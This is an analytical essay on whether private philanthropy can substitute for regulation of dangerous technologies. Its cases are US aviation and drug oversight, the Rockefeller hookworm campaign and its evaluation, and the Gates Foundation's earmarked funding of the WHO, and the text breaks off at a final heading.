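# Philanthropy as a substitute for missing regulation of dangerous technologies

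## What a regulator does, and which parts a donor can pay for

Private donors have sometimes paid for work that people normally expect a government to do. Between 1909 and 1914 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller paid for a campaign against hookworm, a parasitic disease, in the American South. In 1986 American scientists with private backing set up instruments in the Soviet Union that could detect nuclear tests. Other donors have helped to remove weapons-grade uranium from a vulnerable reactor site, and donors now pay organisations to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities, which few laws require. How far private money can replace a regulator depends on what regulators do.

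### Five functions

Regulation usually means "setting and enforcing rules of behaviour for organisations and individuals" (Hood and Scott, 2000, *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*). Any such regime needs rules or goals, a way to detect departures from them, and a way to change the behaviour of those responsible. Scott's *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation* treats this three-part division as conventional. It is easier to see what a donor is paying for with a finer division into five functions: setting standards, obtaining information, inspecting and testing, enforcing, and responding to incidents.

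In US aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets airworthiness standards. A new aircraft needs a certificate that it meets them, so its maker does not decide alone what counts as safe.

Medicines are the clearer case for information and inspection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a drug factory to hand over records before an inspection or in place of one. Its inspectors may also enter the factory at reasonable times, and they usually arrive unannounced for routine checks. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains that refusing entry is itself a violation, and that the law then treats the factory's drugs as "adulterated", whatever is in them. Unreasonable delay can have the same result. One of the agency's examples is leaving the investigator in a conference room without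 the necessary documents.

An accident on 5 January 2024 called for both incident response and enforcement. A door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, examined the plug and found signs that four bolts had been missing before the accident. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair in September 2023 without the required paperwork, so nobody inspected it after they closed it. Such findings depend on access, and the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section allows the board's staff to enter property where an accident has happened and inspect related records.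 The board can recommend action based on its findings but cannot order it.

An FAA directive barred the affected Boeing 737 MAX 9s from flying until they passed an inspection. It covered an estimated 171 aircraft, and each inspection would take four to eight hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*. Twenty months later the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319, which it described as the most it could impose, for hundreds of quality violations at two factories and for interference with safety staff. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had already called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business", and he is probably right about a company of Boeing's size. The flying ban was a heavier sanction, because grounded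 aircraft earn nothing.

### What takes the force of law

A donor could pay for much of this work. The table separates what a private body can do by agreement or without permission from what requires legal compulsion.

| Function | Open to a private body | Needs legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Write a standard and persuade companies, buyers or insurers to adopt it | Bind a company that declines |
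| Information | Gather public data, and receive what companies volunteer | Make a company hand over records it would rather keep |
| Inspection and testing | Test anything on open sale, and visit a site with the owner's permission | Enter without consent |
| Enforcement | Publish findings, end a contract, expel a member | Impose a fine, ban a product, prosecute |
| Incident response | Run a voluntary reporting scheme, study public evidence, advise | Enter the accident site and examine the company's records |

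The right-hand column gives an incomplete picture of enforcement. Scott points out that breaking private rules can have serious consequences where a company needs somebody's approval to stay in business. A supermarket chain can write a private food standard into its contracts and drop a supplier who fails it. The diamond exchanges can suspend or expel a trader who ignores an arbitration ruling, and they post the trader's photograph in trading rooms in other countries. Scott rejects a strict contrast between public rules that officials enforce and private rules that nobody enforces, because enforcement of both is patchy.

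But his argument also shows why a foundation is badly placed to enforce anything. Members obey an association when they need it more than it needs them, and Scott expects the association to go easy on them when it needs them more. A foundation that pays for safety inspections does not even have members. Its contracts are with the organisations it funds, and the companies those organisations want to inspect may lose little by turning them away. Such companies offer voluntary access, which they can withdraw.

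Scott also discusses the enforcement pyramid, a model from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Education and advice form the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, the loss of a licence. Regulators spend most of their time near the base, and companies that want to comply need nothing more. A company that weighs profit against penalty will take the advice seriously only if the regulator can credibly escalate. Donors can pay for education and advice, but for anything higher they need a regulator, a court or a large customer to use their evidence.

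A government can also lend its authority to private people. The FAA lets some Boeing employees perform approved functions on its behalf, which can expose them to pressure from the company that pays them. The FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties over allegations that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on such staff. In a 2025 case, the agency found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of them to sign off a 737 MAX that the person had judged non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. An inspector paid by a foundation would be independent of the company but, unlike these employees, would have no legal mandate.

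### Substitute, bridge and complement

Suppose a country has 400 fireworks depots, and each should have an annual safety inspection that costs $5,000, for a total of $2 million a year. Suppose also, for now, that every owner lets the inspectors in.

A foundation's money is a substitute when it pays for work that a government could do but doesn't, as when the ministry inspects no depots and the foundation pays the $2 million for inspections every year. The money is bridge funding when it is meant to last only until a government takes over, as when the foundation pays $2 million in the first year and $1 million in the second, while the ministry pays the other $1 million in the second year and everything from the third. The money is a complement when it adds to the government's work without replacing any of it. For example, the ministry already inspects all 400 depots, and the foundation spends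 $200,000 on a separate team that re-inspects 40 of them to check how well the ministry's inspectors do their work.

In the first year, a substitute and a bridge both produce 400 inspections, all paid for by the foundation. If the foundation stops paying in the third year, the country still has 400 inspections under the bridge but none under the substitute. The difference depends on the ministry's commitment to take over the cost, not on the donor's intentions. People can call a grant a bridge even when no official has made that commitment.

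Crowding out is a fall in public spending, staffing or rule-making caused by private provision, and crowding in is a rise caused the same way. Suppose the ministry spends $1 million to inspect 200 depots, and the foundation offers another $1 million to inspect the remaining 200. If the ministry responds by cutting its own budget to $600,000, it inspects only 120, and the total is 320. The country gains 120 inspections from a donation that paid for 200, and 40 cents of every donated dollar has in effect gone to the ministry's other purposes. If the ministry instead raises its budget because it likes the results, the foundation has crowded in public money.

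Whether a donor's money crowds out public spending depends on what would have happened without it. If the ministry would have cut its budget to $600,000 anyway, the foundation crowded out nothing. Donor-funded inspections can also substitute for public ones without crowding anything out, if the government would never have inspected the depots. The effect on rule-making is the hardest to detect. A parliament might drop a bill for compulsory inspections because the depots already seem well supervised, and this would not show up in any budget.

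If 60 of the 400 owners instead refuse to admit the foundation's inspectors, more money will not get the inspectors in. Those 60 are also more likely than the rest to have something to hide, so the foundation's results would make the country's depots look safer than they are.

### What a foundation is

A foundation is a private body that gives away a donor's fortune or an endowment, which is invested money whose returns pay for grants. Neither voters nor shareholders can remove its trustees. The Global Solutions Initiative (2022) describes foundations as accountable to neither markets nor voters, and counts this as a strength because they can take up unpopular causes and wait a long time for results. It concedes that the same independence makes them poor at picking up signals from outside. Hammack and Anheier (2010), in *American Foundations*, counted more than 112,000 grant-making foundations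 in the United States in 2008, with over $627 billion in assets.

American law requires a private foundation to spend a minimum amount each year but leaves the choice of cause almost entirely to the trustees. The minimum is generally 5 percent of the value of the foundation's investments, according to the accounting firm HBK, so one with $1 billion invested must spend roughly $50 million. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, in the text current in February 2026, imposes a 30 percent tax on any shortfall. If the foundation does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), it owes a further tax of 100 percent, according to the IRS's page of the same title.

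The limits on lobbying matter more here, because donor funding meant to be temporary often needs a new law before government can take over. A private foundation that spends money to influence legislation pays a tax so heavy that it "generally acts as a lobbying prohibition", according to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*. Legislation includes bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as referendums. It does not include rules that an agency writes under an existing law, so a foundation can pay engineers to argue before the FAA for a stricter standard. Under an exception described on the IRS's *Taxable expenditures* page, a foundation can also pay for public discussion of a broad problem, even one that people would expect the government to solve, provided that the discussion does not address the merits of a particular bill.

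Advocacy groups work under looser rules. Ordinary public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Social welfare organisations, called 501(c)(4) groups after their section of the tax code, may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections if that is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A donor who wants Congress to pass a specific safety bill therefore has to give to such a group directly, usually without a tax deduction, or spend personal money on the campaign. A foundation can pay for research showing why a law is needed and for a trial of the inspections it would require.

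### Three questions to put to each case

To whom did the donors answer? Accountability means that affected people, or their representatives, can demand reasons from a decision-maker and impose consequences. Public regulators do not always do well by this test, but there are ways to hold them to account. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB publicly found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix a known problem, a Senate panel investigated, and Congress could have rewritten the agency's powers or cut its budget. A privately funded programme does well by the same test if somebody outside the foundation, such as a state health board free to refuse the money, could have stopped or changed the work, and badly if only the trustees could. Publishing its reasons meets only half of the definition if the foundation can safely ignore every reply.

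Donor money can displace public action or prompt it. The best outcome is a rise in public spending, staffing or rules that would not have happened without the donor. It is acceptable for nothing to change if the government would have done nothing anyway. A public budget that shrinks as the private one grows is a bad sign, and it is worse if officials cite the private programme as their reason to shelve a law. The donor's effect is usually hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same government without the donor. Comparisons with similar places that received no money help, as do records of what officials had planned beforehand.

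Durability means that the work continues after the original donor stops paying. The outcome is good if a government or several other funders take over the cost and keep the trained staff, and bad if the programme closes with the job unfinished and its skills and data are lost. Some jobs do end, however. Once a reactor site holds no more weapons-grade uranium, nobody needs to pay to remove it again, so closing that programme counts as success.

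The hookworm campaign and the Gates Foundation's funding of the World Health Organization are limited as comparisons because they concern missing public services more than missing rules. People with hookworm generally want the cure, and a doctor needs no power of entry to provide it, but a company may want to keep an inspector out. We therefore cannot learn from the health cases whether a privately paid body could make an unwilling company comply. We can still learn a lot from them about the three questions, which are about relations between a donor, a government and the public, because those relations are similar whether the money buys medicine or inspections. Health philanthropy also has a long record. Historians have been able to follow what the southern states did after the hookworm money stopped in 1914, but nobody can yet do the same for the testing of AI.

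## Hookworm in the American South: a private health campaign run through the states, 1909–1914

Hookworms are parasites about a centimetre long that live in the human gut and feed on blood. Their eggs leave the body in faeces and hatch in warm, damp soil, and the larvae enter new hosts through the skin, usually between the toes of bare feet. The disease rarely kills directly, but it stunts children and leaves adults anaemic and tired. Around 1910 it was very common in the rural American South, where most homes and schools had no sanitary privy (an outdoor toilet that keeps waste off the ground). Treatment with thymol and Epsom salts worked within a day, but people who kept walking barefoot on fouled ground could catch the worms again.

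According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Charles Stiles, a zoologist in the federal public health service, lobbied for years for a campaign against hookworm, but even his own agency did not consider it urgent. He had more success with Frederick Gates, John D. Rockefeller's closest adviser. In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million to set up the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease, substituting private money for public spending.

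### How the commission worked

Rockefeller chose the commission's members himself. *Second International Conference on Leprosy*, a medical notice from the time, lists twelve of them, including Stiles, Gates, Rockefeller's son and his lawyer for charitable gifts, along with medical scientists and southern educators. The board hired Wickliffe Rose, a philosophy professor and college dean from Tennessee, to run the campaign.

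Rose worked through state governments, paying for a full-time sanitary director and staff in each of eleven states, which each state had to take into its board of health. Most of these boards were weak. In 1910 only four of twelve southern states had one with a budget or any real legal power. A purely private programme would probably have been quicker to start, but according to the historian Benjamin Soskis, in *The Return of Hookworm and the Limits of Public Health Philanthropy* (2017), the commission's officers believed southerners would accept the work and keep paying for it only if public institutions did it. They also hoped that curing one disease would persuade legislators to pay for public health in general.

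The travelling dispensary became the commission's main method. The first opened in Marion County, Mississippi, in December 1910 and drew such crowds that Rose told his other state directors to copy it. A dispensary usually ran for about six weeks. Staff looked for hookworm eggs in stool samples, gave out medicine the same day and lectured on privies. They also let patients and their neighbours look through the microscope, which was important because many southerners thought the disease was a hoax. According to one rumour, Rockefeller was about to corner the leather market and wanted to sell them shoes.

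From 1911 the commission also surveyed schoolchildren by microscope, because its staff had found they could not reliably diagnose the disease by eye. About 40 percent of rural southern children had hookworm, according to *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South Reflected and Reinforced Systemic Racial Health Inequality*. In *War on the Hookworm* (1912), the physician in charge of the Texas campaign reported that rates among rural schoolchildren in the other ten states ranged from about 2 to 90 percent, depending on the place.

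The commission ran 517 dispensary campaigns, examined 692,765 samples and treated 382,129 people, according to Chaves-Carballo, in *The germ of laziness* (2021). It counted people as treated if they received medicine, and the staff rarely checked whether they had taken it. Rose described the campaign as reaching 20 to 25 million people, mostly through education. By that estimate, fewer than 2 percent of them got treatment. The commission's leaders knew they would not eradicate hookworm, but they kept "Eradication" in the name because it made the work sound urgent.

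### Officials who could refuse

Some states turned the commission down. Texas stayed out until 1912. Its governor had declared that "Texas can better endure the hookworm than lay itself debtor to Rockefeller", but a Texas medical editorial, *The Hook Worm* (1911), explained that the state had to put up money of its own and had none available. The attorneys general of South Carolina and Mississippi tried to stop counties from supporting the work, though both eventually backed down.

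Arkansas held out longest and had no working health board until 1913. In 1911 the commission's man there, Morgan Smith, got a public health bill through the legislature, but it disappeared somewhere between the House and the Senate. With hours to spare he found a printed copy, and the governor signed it. The attorney general then ruled that the legislature had not passed the signed version, because it differed in a minor detail from the original.

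Counties could also refuse a dispensary, because Rose insisted that they pay its local costs. By the end of 1914, 99 percent of counties in North Carolina and 93 percent in Mississippi had voted money for one, compared with only about half in Arkansas and about a quarter in five other states. One North Carolina county withdrew its grant because the commissioners feared that voters would ruin their party for spending taxes on hookworm. The counties that refused were often the poorest or the most hostile to public health. Elman, McGuire and Wittman (2014), in *The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission and Hookworm in the American South*, concluded that this uneven coverage reduced the commission's ability to measure, treat and eradicate the disease.

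This is a fairly good record on accountability, but the commission did not always want voters to know what their officials had agreed to. In Tennessee, the state director, Olin West, asked the commission not to publicise four counties' decision to build sanitary privies for their schools, because he expected taxpayers to "raise a howl".

Southern officials also had no say in when Rockefeller's money stopped, though their states could refuse it. Gates closed the commission on 31 December 1914, little more than a year after Arkansas had let it in. Rose thought this was too soon. Gates believed that a donor should leave once people had seen the value of the work and could pay for it themselves, and he was eager to move the effort overseas. William Schambra, a critic of large foundations, replied to Soskis that the closure showed a lack of discipline to finish the job. Soskis thinks it followed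 from a sincere belief that donors should not make the public dependent on them. In either case, counties that had not yet had a dispensary would not get one from the commission.

### Rules for leaving

By then the Rockefeller Foundation had set up a successor, the International Health Commission (later the International Health Board and then the International Health Division), to do similar work abroad. Its members agreed to give aid to governments and not individuals, to limit how long it lasted so that it encouraged self-help rather than dependence, and to withhold it from anyone who seemed unlikely to continue the work afterwards. These rules amounted to bridge funding, and they rested on Rose's view that public health was fundamentally a government's job.

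The handover worked in the South, although it took much longer than five years. State appropriations for public health rose by more than 80 percent while the Sanitary Commission was operating, according to Soskis. The foundation's new health commission then continued the work in eight southern states. In 1934 the federal government began funding rural health units, with $1 million, and the foundation then started to withdraw. By 1939 the foundation had spent over $2.7 million on rural health, and more than 1,370 American counties had full-time health directors, compared with a handful thirty years earlier.

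Some of this growth would probably not have happened for many years without Rockefeller's money. Southern legislatures had set up boards of health from the 1870s onwards but repeatedly declined to fund them. The sudden growth after 1910, in states where the commission was paying staff and pressing for new laws, looks like crowding in. But part of the 80 percent was money that counties had to pay for their dispensaries in order to take part. States outside the South had already built health departments, and the southern states might have followed eventually. The Surgeon General gave the foundation a good deal of the credit in 1939, but the quotation comes from a confidential bulletin for the foundation's own trustees.

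The foundation began intensive work in Madras, India, in 1922, but the campaign failed. The staff could not handle the number of infected people, many of whom moved around for work. Poverty and caste made it hard to build privies, and the colonial government would not pay for sanitation. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the results were mixed when the campaign ended in 1928. More people knew about hookworm, but the disease remained and the campaign had attracted no local money. After that, the foundation ran hookworm campaigns only in places that already had latrines.

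Both campaigns followed the first two rules, so the difference lay in the third. Donors cannot easily tell in advance who will carry on the work. In the South, the test was whether a county voted money before the dispensary arrived. In Madras, the foundation paid for surveys, treatment and education and trusted the government to provide the rest. This arrangement had already caused trouble in British Guiana, the foundation's first overseas campaign, where colonial officials thought the foundation was rich enough to pay for everything, including privies. The policy of working only where there were latrines restored a test like the one in the South.

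Such a test has the drawback of steering money towards the governments that need it least. Costa Rica is an extreme case. In 1910 its government approved about $10,000 a year to test and treat people for hookworm, and by 1913 the programme was treating almost 20,000 people annually (Palmer 1998, *Central American Encounters with Rockefeller Public Health, 1914-1921*). The foundation's representative was surprised to learn of it when he arrived in 1914. A government that had already started such a programme was almost certain to continue it, but was also the least likely to have needed a donor to begin.

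### Did children do better at school and at work?

The best-known evidence that the campaign improved people's lives comes from the economist Hoyt Bleakley, who published a study of it in 2007. If curing hookworm helped children, he reasoned, then children in the places with the most hookworm should have gained the most. In simplified form, his equation was:

*Y* = *β* × (*H* × *E*) + place effect + time effect + other controls

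*Y* is an outcome, such as whether a child attends school. *H* is the local infection rate before the campaign, and *E* is exposure to the campaign. The place effect removes lasting differences between areas such as the coastal plain and the mountains, and the time effect removes changes that happened everywhere. *β* is then the extra gain in high-hookworm places after the campaign.

For schooling, Bleakley compared groups of counties within the eleven states, setting *E* to 0 for censuses up to 1910 and 1 from 1920. For adult earnings, he compared people by state of birth so that he could include those who had moved away. Here *E* was the number of childhood years, up to 19, that a person lived after 1910. Someone born in 1900 scored 9, and anyone born in 1910 or later scored 19. Censuses before 1940 did not record income, so he used the typical pay for each person's occupation.

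He found large gains. In 1870, a county with an infection rate 10 percentage points higher had school attendance about 1 point lower. That gap barely changed until 1910 but had disappeared by 1920. People born in the worst-affected states also caught up in earnings, at about the time his measure of exposure predicted.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, rebuilt the study from old government reports and newer census files because Bleakley said his original data were no longer accessible. Roodman (2017), in *Replication and Reanalysis of Bleakley (2007)*, used about 100 times as many census records. He agreed that high-hookworm places caught up, but asked whether they caught up faster when the campaign arrived, because the equation credits the campaign with progress that may have begun earlier.

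He did not find convincing evidence that they did. In the larger dataset, the gap in schooling began to close around 1880, about 30 years before the first dispensary. When he added all of Bleakley's controls for health, education, farming and race, most of the schooling gain disappeared. Earnings rose almost steadily across three generations, with no significant change in trend for people born in 1891, the last who were too old to benefit, or in 1910, the first who could benefit for their whole childhood. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that took part in the reanalysis, was recommending deworming charities when it published these findings, so it had no obvious motive to want them.

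Bleakley stood by his conclusions. In his *Corrigenda for "Disease and Development"* (2017), he corrected a number of errors and omissions, none of which he thought important to the result. He also argued that it was inappropriate to look for bends at two exact birth years, because the campaign did not happen all at once, children of different ages had different rates of infection, and the same infection might do more harm at one age than at another. These factors would make the bends that Roodman was looking for more gradual.

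The objection is reasonable for the earnings test but much weaker for the schooling result, because a gradual campaign that started in 1910 cannot explain progress that started in 1880. Bleakley also acknowledged in the corrigenda that his earnings estimates do not hold up after controlling for more complicated long-term trends. Roodman's method can also detect a real effect. *Malaria eradication in the Americas* (Roodman 2018), a similar reanalysis of Bleakley's work on malaria, found that the income gains largely held up in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and perhaps in the United States.

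*Unhooking the Past*, a study of lifespans by Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, is more favourable to the campaign. It linked the death records of men who died between 1975 and 2005 to the counties where they were born. Men born after the campaign began lived about 1.3 months longer for each standard deviation of extra treatment in their county, and the effect was about 1.7 times as large for nonwhite men as for white men. The estimate allows for a steady trend in each county, which partly answers the kind of objection that Roodman raised. But men who were already children in 1910 showed no clear benefit, although children of that age attended the schools that the commission surveyed. Cleaner surroundings or better local health services would explain this pattern more easily than medicine would, and some unrelated change in the same counties might also explain it.

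The same study estimates that only about 11 percent of people received treatment, even in the more heavily treated counties. At that scale, the campaign probably helped hundreds of thousands of people without visibly changing schooling or earnings across the region. The evidence that it built health departments is stronger than the evidence that it made the South richer.

### Black southerners and the campaign

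In 1900, about 90 percent of Black Americans lived in the South, where Jim Crow laws and customs segregated them and took away most of their votes. The officials who could refuse the commission's money therefore answered to white voters. A Black family on a plantation might have a great deal at stake in a county's decision about a dispensary but no way to influence it.

Rose maintained that the campaign operated "without race distinction". Its dispensaries did treat Black patients, but the photographs in its reports show segregated groups. The commission hired no Black physicians in any state, although qualified candidates were available. John Kenney of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, asked the state director to appoint one, arguing that a Black doctor could reach people whom white doctors could not. Rose agreed in principle and expected some special work of that kind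 to develop eventually, but the commission closed before it did.

The commission did not record its results by race either. Black doctors wanted to know how common hookworm was in their communities, and their professional body, the National Medical Association, formed its own commission to study the disease. Its 1912 report praised the free treatment and expressed "slight disappointment" about the missing figures.

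Black southerners had built a public health movement before Rockefeller's. The Tuskegee Woman's Club began health work in the 1890s, and its members visited plantations to teach people about food, tuberculosis and typhoid. The reformer Lugenia Burns Hope founded the Neighborhood Union in Atlanta in 1908. It opened a clinic in 1915, and by 1930 thousands of Black residents relied on its clinics for basic care. In 1913 the Negro Organization Society held a clean-up week in Virginia that drew 130,000 people, Black and white. These groups also pressed officials for clean water and sewers in Black neighbourhoods, which the commission did not do.

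Some of their programmes lasted for decades. A travelling school that taught farming and hygiene from a mule-drawn wagon began in Alabama in 1906, with support from another Rockefeller board and the federal Department of Agriculture, and ran until 1944. When it needed a truck in 1923, 30,000 Black farmers paid for one. National Negro Health Week lasted until 1951.

The commission had limited room to work with these groups as equals. It could not enter a county without the consent of white officials, and Arkansas shows how easily they could block it. An open challenge to segregation might well have ended the campaign in several states, including its treatment of Black patients. But hiring a few Black doctors or counting patients by race would have been a much smaller step, and there is no record that anyone at the commission tried either and was refused. *How the Struggle for Public Health*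 argues that the failure to work with these groups as equals had lasting effects, because it helped to keep Black doctors out of the state health departments that the commission was creating. Working through governments gave the campaign legitimacy with the people those governments represented, but in the South of 1910 that left out a large share of the people with hookworm.

### Hookworm in Alabama, 2017 and 2023

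The Rockefeller Foundation claimed in 1926 that it had eradicated hookworm from the United States, but later investigators found that the disease persisted. It had become much rarer, with prevalence falling by as much as two-thirds by 1930, according to Soskis. Most Americans eventually assumed it was gone.

*Human Intestinal Parasite Burden and Poor Sanitation in Rural Alabama* (McKenna, McAtee and colleagues, 2017) reported hookworm DNA in 19 of 55 stool samples from Lowndes County, a poor and mostly Black county where many homes had no sewer connection. A private septic tank there could cost up to $15,000, close to a year's income for many residents, so some families piped raw sewage onto nearby land. Soskis took the finding as a warning to donors. He wrote that a philanthropist who hands a programme to the state depends on that state and on whoever holds power in it, and that the southern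 states had developed public health and Jim Crow at the same time.

The finding now looks less secure than it did when he wrote. The 55 samples came from only 24 households. *Cross-Sectional Study of Soil-Transmitted Helminthiases in Black Belt Region of Alabama, USA* (Poole, Barker and colleagues, 2023) used microscopy to test samples from 704 children in the same part of the state, and DNA tests on some of them. None had hookworm, according to UAB News (2023), the news service of the university that led the work. *Surveillance for Soil-Transmitted Helminths in High-Risk County, Mississippi, USA* found no worms in 277 children. The Alabama survey does not quite rule out the earlier result, because it enrolled only 9 percent of Lowndes County's children aged 10 to 14, compared with 25 percent in neighbouring Wilcox County. Hookworm may survive in a few households, but there is no good evidence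 that it has returned to the region on any scale.

The handover was weaker on sanitation than on the disease itself. The commission paid for doctors, microscopes and lectures but left counties and families to pay for privies and sewers. In 1940 Black southerners were still much less likely to have an indoor toilet than Black people elsewhere in the country, and 12 percent of the children in the 2023 survey lived in homes that discharged untreated sewage. Monitoring also lapsed. The last comprehensive survey of the Southeast for hookworm and similar parasites was in 1975, according to *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children*, and Mississippi's health department received its last hookworm report in 1992, after doctors had largely stopped reporting such infections.

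## The Gates Foundation and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, sets international health standards, tracks outbreaks and advises governments. Its member states govern it through the World Health Assembly, where each country has one vote. The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and his then wife Melinda set up the Gates Foundation in 2000, and in recent years it has been the WHO's second-largest funder, after the United States. Bill Gates is not related to Frederick Gates, who closed the Rockefeller hookworm campaign. That campaign lasted five years and the southern states eventually took over its work, but governments have not taken over the parts of the WHO's work that the Gates Foundation has funded for about 25 years.

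### Dues and earmarked money

Every member state owes the WHO annual dues, known as assessed contributions. The United Nations calculates each country's share mainly from its gross domestic product, and the Assembly approves the scale every two years, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. For 2022 and 2023 together, the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize owed $9,970. The WHO can spend this money on whatever its programme requires. The rest of its income is voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others. Almost all of these are earmarked, so the WHO may spend them only on a purpose the donor has chosen.

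Dues made up three-quarters of the WHO's revenue in the 1970s, but voluntary contributions had overtaken them by the early 1990s. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, trace the reversal to two decisions by the member states. In the early 1980s the World Health Assembly froze dues except for an annual inflation adjustment, and in 1993 it dropped the adjustment too. At 2.5 percent inflation, a frozen sum loses almost 40 percent of its buying power in 20 years. Voluntary contributions rose from 75 percent of the WHO's two-year budget in 2010–11 to 88 percent in 2020–21, although emergency donations during the pandemic inflated the later figure. They still made up 83 percent of its $3.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to the online magazine Think Global Health.

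The WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021. In 2025, only 8 percent of the voluntary money in its budget was fully flexible or restricted only to a broad theme. A director-general who wants more staff for diabetes cannot pay for them out of a polio grant. Even when the WHO received about $2.2 billion more than its approved budget for 2020–21, none of the surplus went to the base budget, which pays for its core work.

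### Where the foundation's money went

In October 2025, researchers at Queen Mary University of London published *Who's leading WHO?* in *BMJ Global Health*. From the Gates Foundation's public records of more than 36,000 grants, they identified 640 that went to the WHO between 2000 and 2024 and sorted them by disease, health issue and activity. These grants came to $5.5 billion, or 6.4 percent of the foundation's giving over the period. The foundation supplied 9.5 percent of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. In an earlier version of the analysis, with data up to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that the foundation had earmarked every grant to the WHO.

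The table gives the main amounts, as reported in the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, and in *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, an account by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The categories overlap because much of the polio money also paid for vaccination.

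| Purpose | Grants to the WHO, 2000–2024 | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | $3.2 billion | 58% |
| Vaccine projects of all kinds | $2.9 billion | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer, mostly through vaccines | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
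| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The foundation gave the WHO about 85 times as much for polio as for health systems, meaning the clinics, staff and supply chains that all treatment depends on. In 2022 and 2023 it provided 56.5 percent of the WHO's money for polio eradication, so its trustees could have cut more than half of that budget on their own.

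The researchers put the share for non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes, below 1 percent, although these diseases cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide. Counting the grants on cervical cancer and smoking would raise the share to about 2 percent. The $5.5 billion also leaves out money that reached the WHO indirectly. The foundation helps fund Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and Gavi funds some of the WHO's work.

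### Who sets the priorities?

The Queen Mary researchers argue that dues are far too low to pay for the WHO's strategy, so it has to take earmarked money, which gives the fields donors favour more than they need and the others too little. The foundation prefers to fight infectious diseases with vaccines, which leaves out much of what the WHO considers important. The researchers accept that this does no harm where another donor pays, as with health systems, but a subject that interests no large donor becomes a "pocket of poverty" in the WHO's budget.

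In reply, the WHO told CIDRAP that its work with the foundation had saved millions of lives, and that building capacity in one area of health can benefit others. It has long maintained that donors do not set its agenda. According to Devex's *Big concerns over Gates Foundation's potential to become largest WHO donor*, the WHO refuses money for any activity outside the plans its member states have agreed. Polio eradication meets that condition, because the World Health Assembly voted for it in 1988, twelve years before the foundation existed.

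This is a good answer to the charge that the foundation invented the WHO's priorities, but a weaker answer to the charge that it chooses among them. The member states have agreed to far more work than their dues can pay for, so the plan is partly a list of things the WHO would do if somebody paid. Donors decide which of them happen by earmarking their grants. In theory, poorer countries have a majority in the Assembly, but donors make grant agreements with the WHO's staff rather than with the Assembly.

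The study measured where the money went, so it cannot show what the WHO would have done without it. If the foundation had given nothing for polio, health systems would not have received more money. The grants could still have drawn staff and managers away from other work, but measuring that would take evidence from inside the organisation.

Governments have similar preferences when they allocate aid. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, a 2026 study, classified $332 billion of official aid for specific diseases between 2000 and 2022. Infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions received 97.5 percent, and non-communicable diseases received 2.5 percent. If the WHO relied only on earmarked grants from governments, it would probably neglect heart disease too. The foundation's concentration on polio is much more unusual, and malaria and HIV do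 far more harm than polio today.

The researchers put most of the blame on governments, writing that "it is the member states' failure to increase assessed contributions" that has forced the WHO to rely on donors. The timing supports this, since the Assembly froze dues for the second time seven years before the foundation opened. There is a wider debate about whether health aid displaces domestic budgets, and the foundation's money may have made it easier for governments to keep the freeze. But in 2022, while the foundation was giving heavily, member states agreed to raise dues until they covered half of the base budget by 2030–31, up from 16 percent in 2020–21. The foundation's money therefore cannot have removed all the pressure on them.

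The foundation's position is close to that of its critics. A spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments have the primary responsibility to fund and lead the WHO, and that the foundation hoped its share of WHO funding would shrink as they did so.

This arrangement is more accountable than some of the alternatives. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*, a 2025 study, compared the WHO with partnerships such as Gavi, whose boards include private members. Judging by seats on the governing bodies, it found that poorer countries generally have less influence in the partnerships than at the WHO, and that rich countries have more. Member states could also tell the WHO to refuse a grant, much as a southern county could refuse a hookworm dispensary. But the WHO would have to give up most of its polio programme, whereas a county gave up only a six-week clinic.

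### What the money achieved

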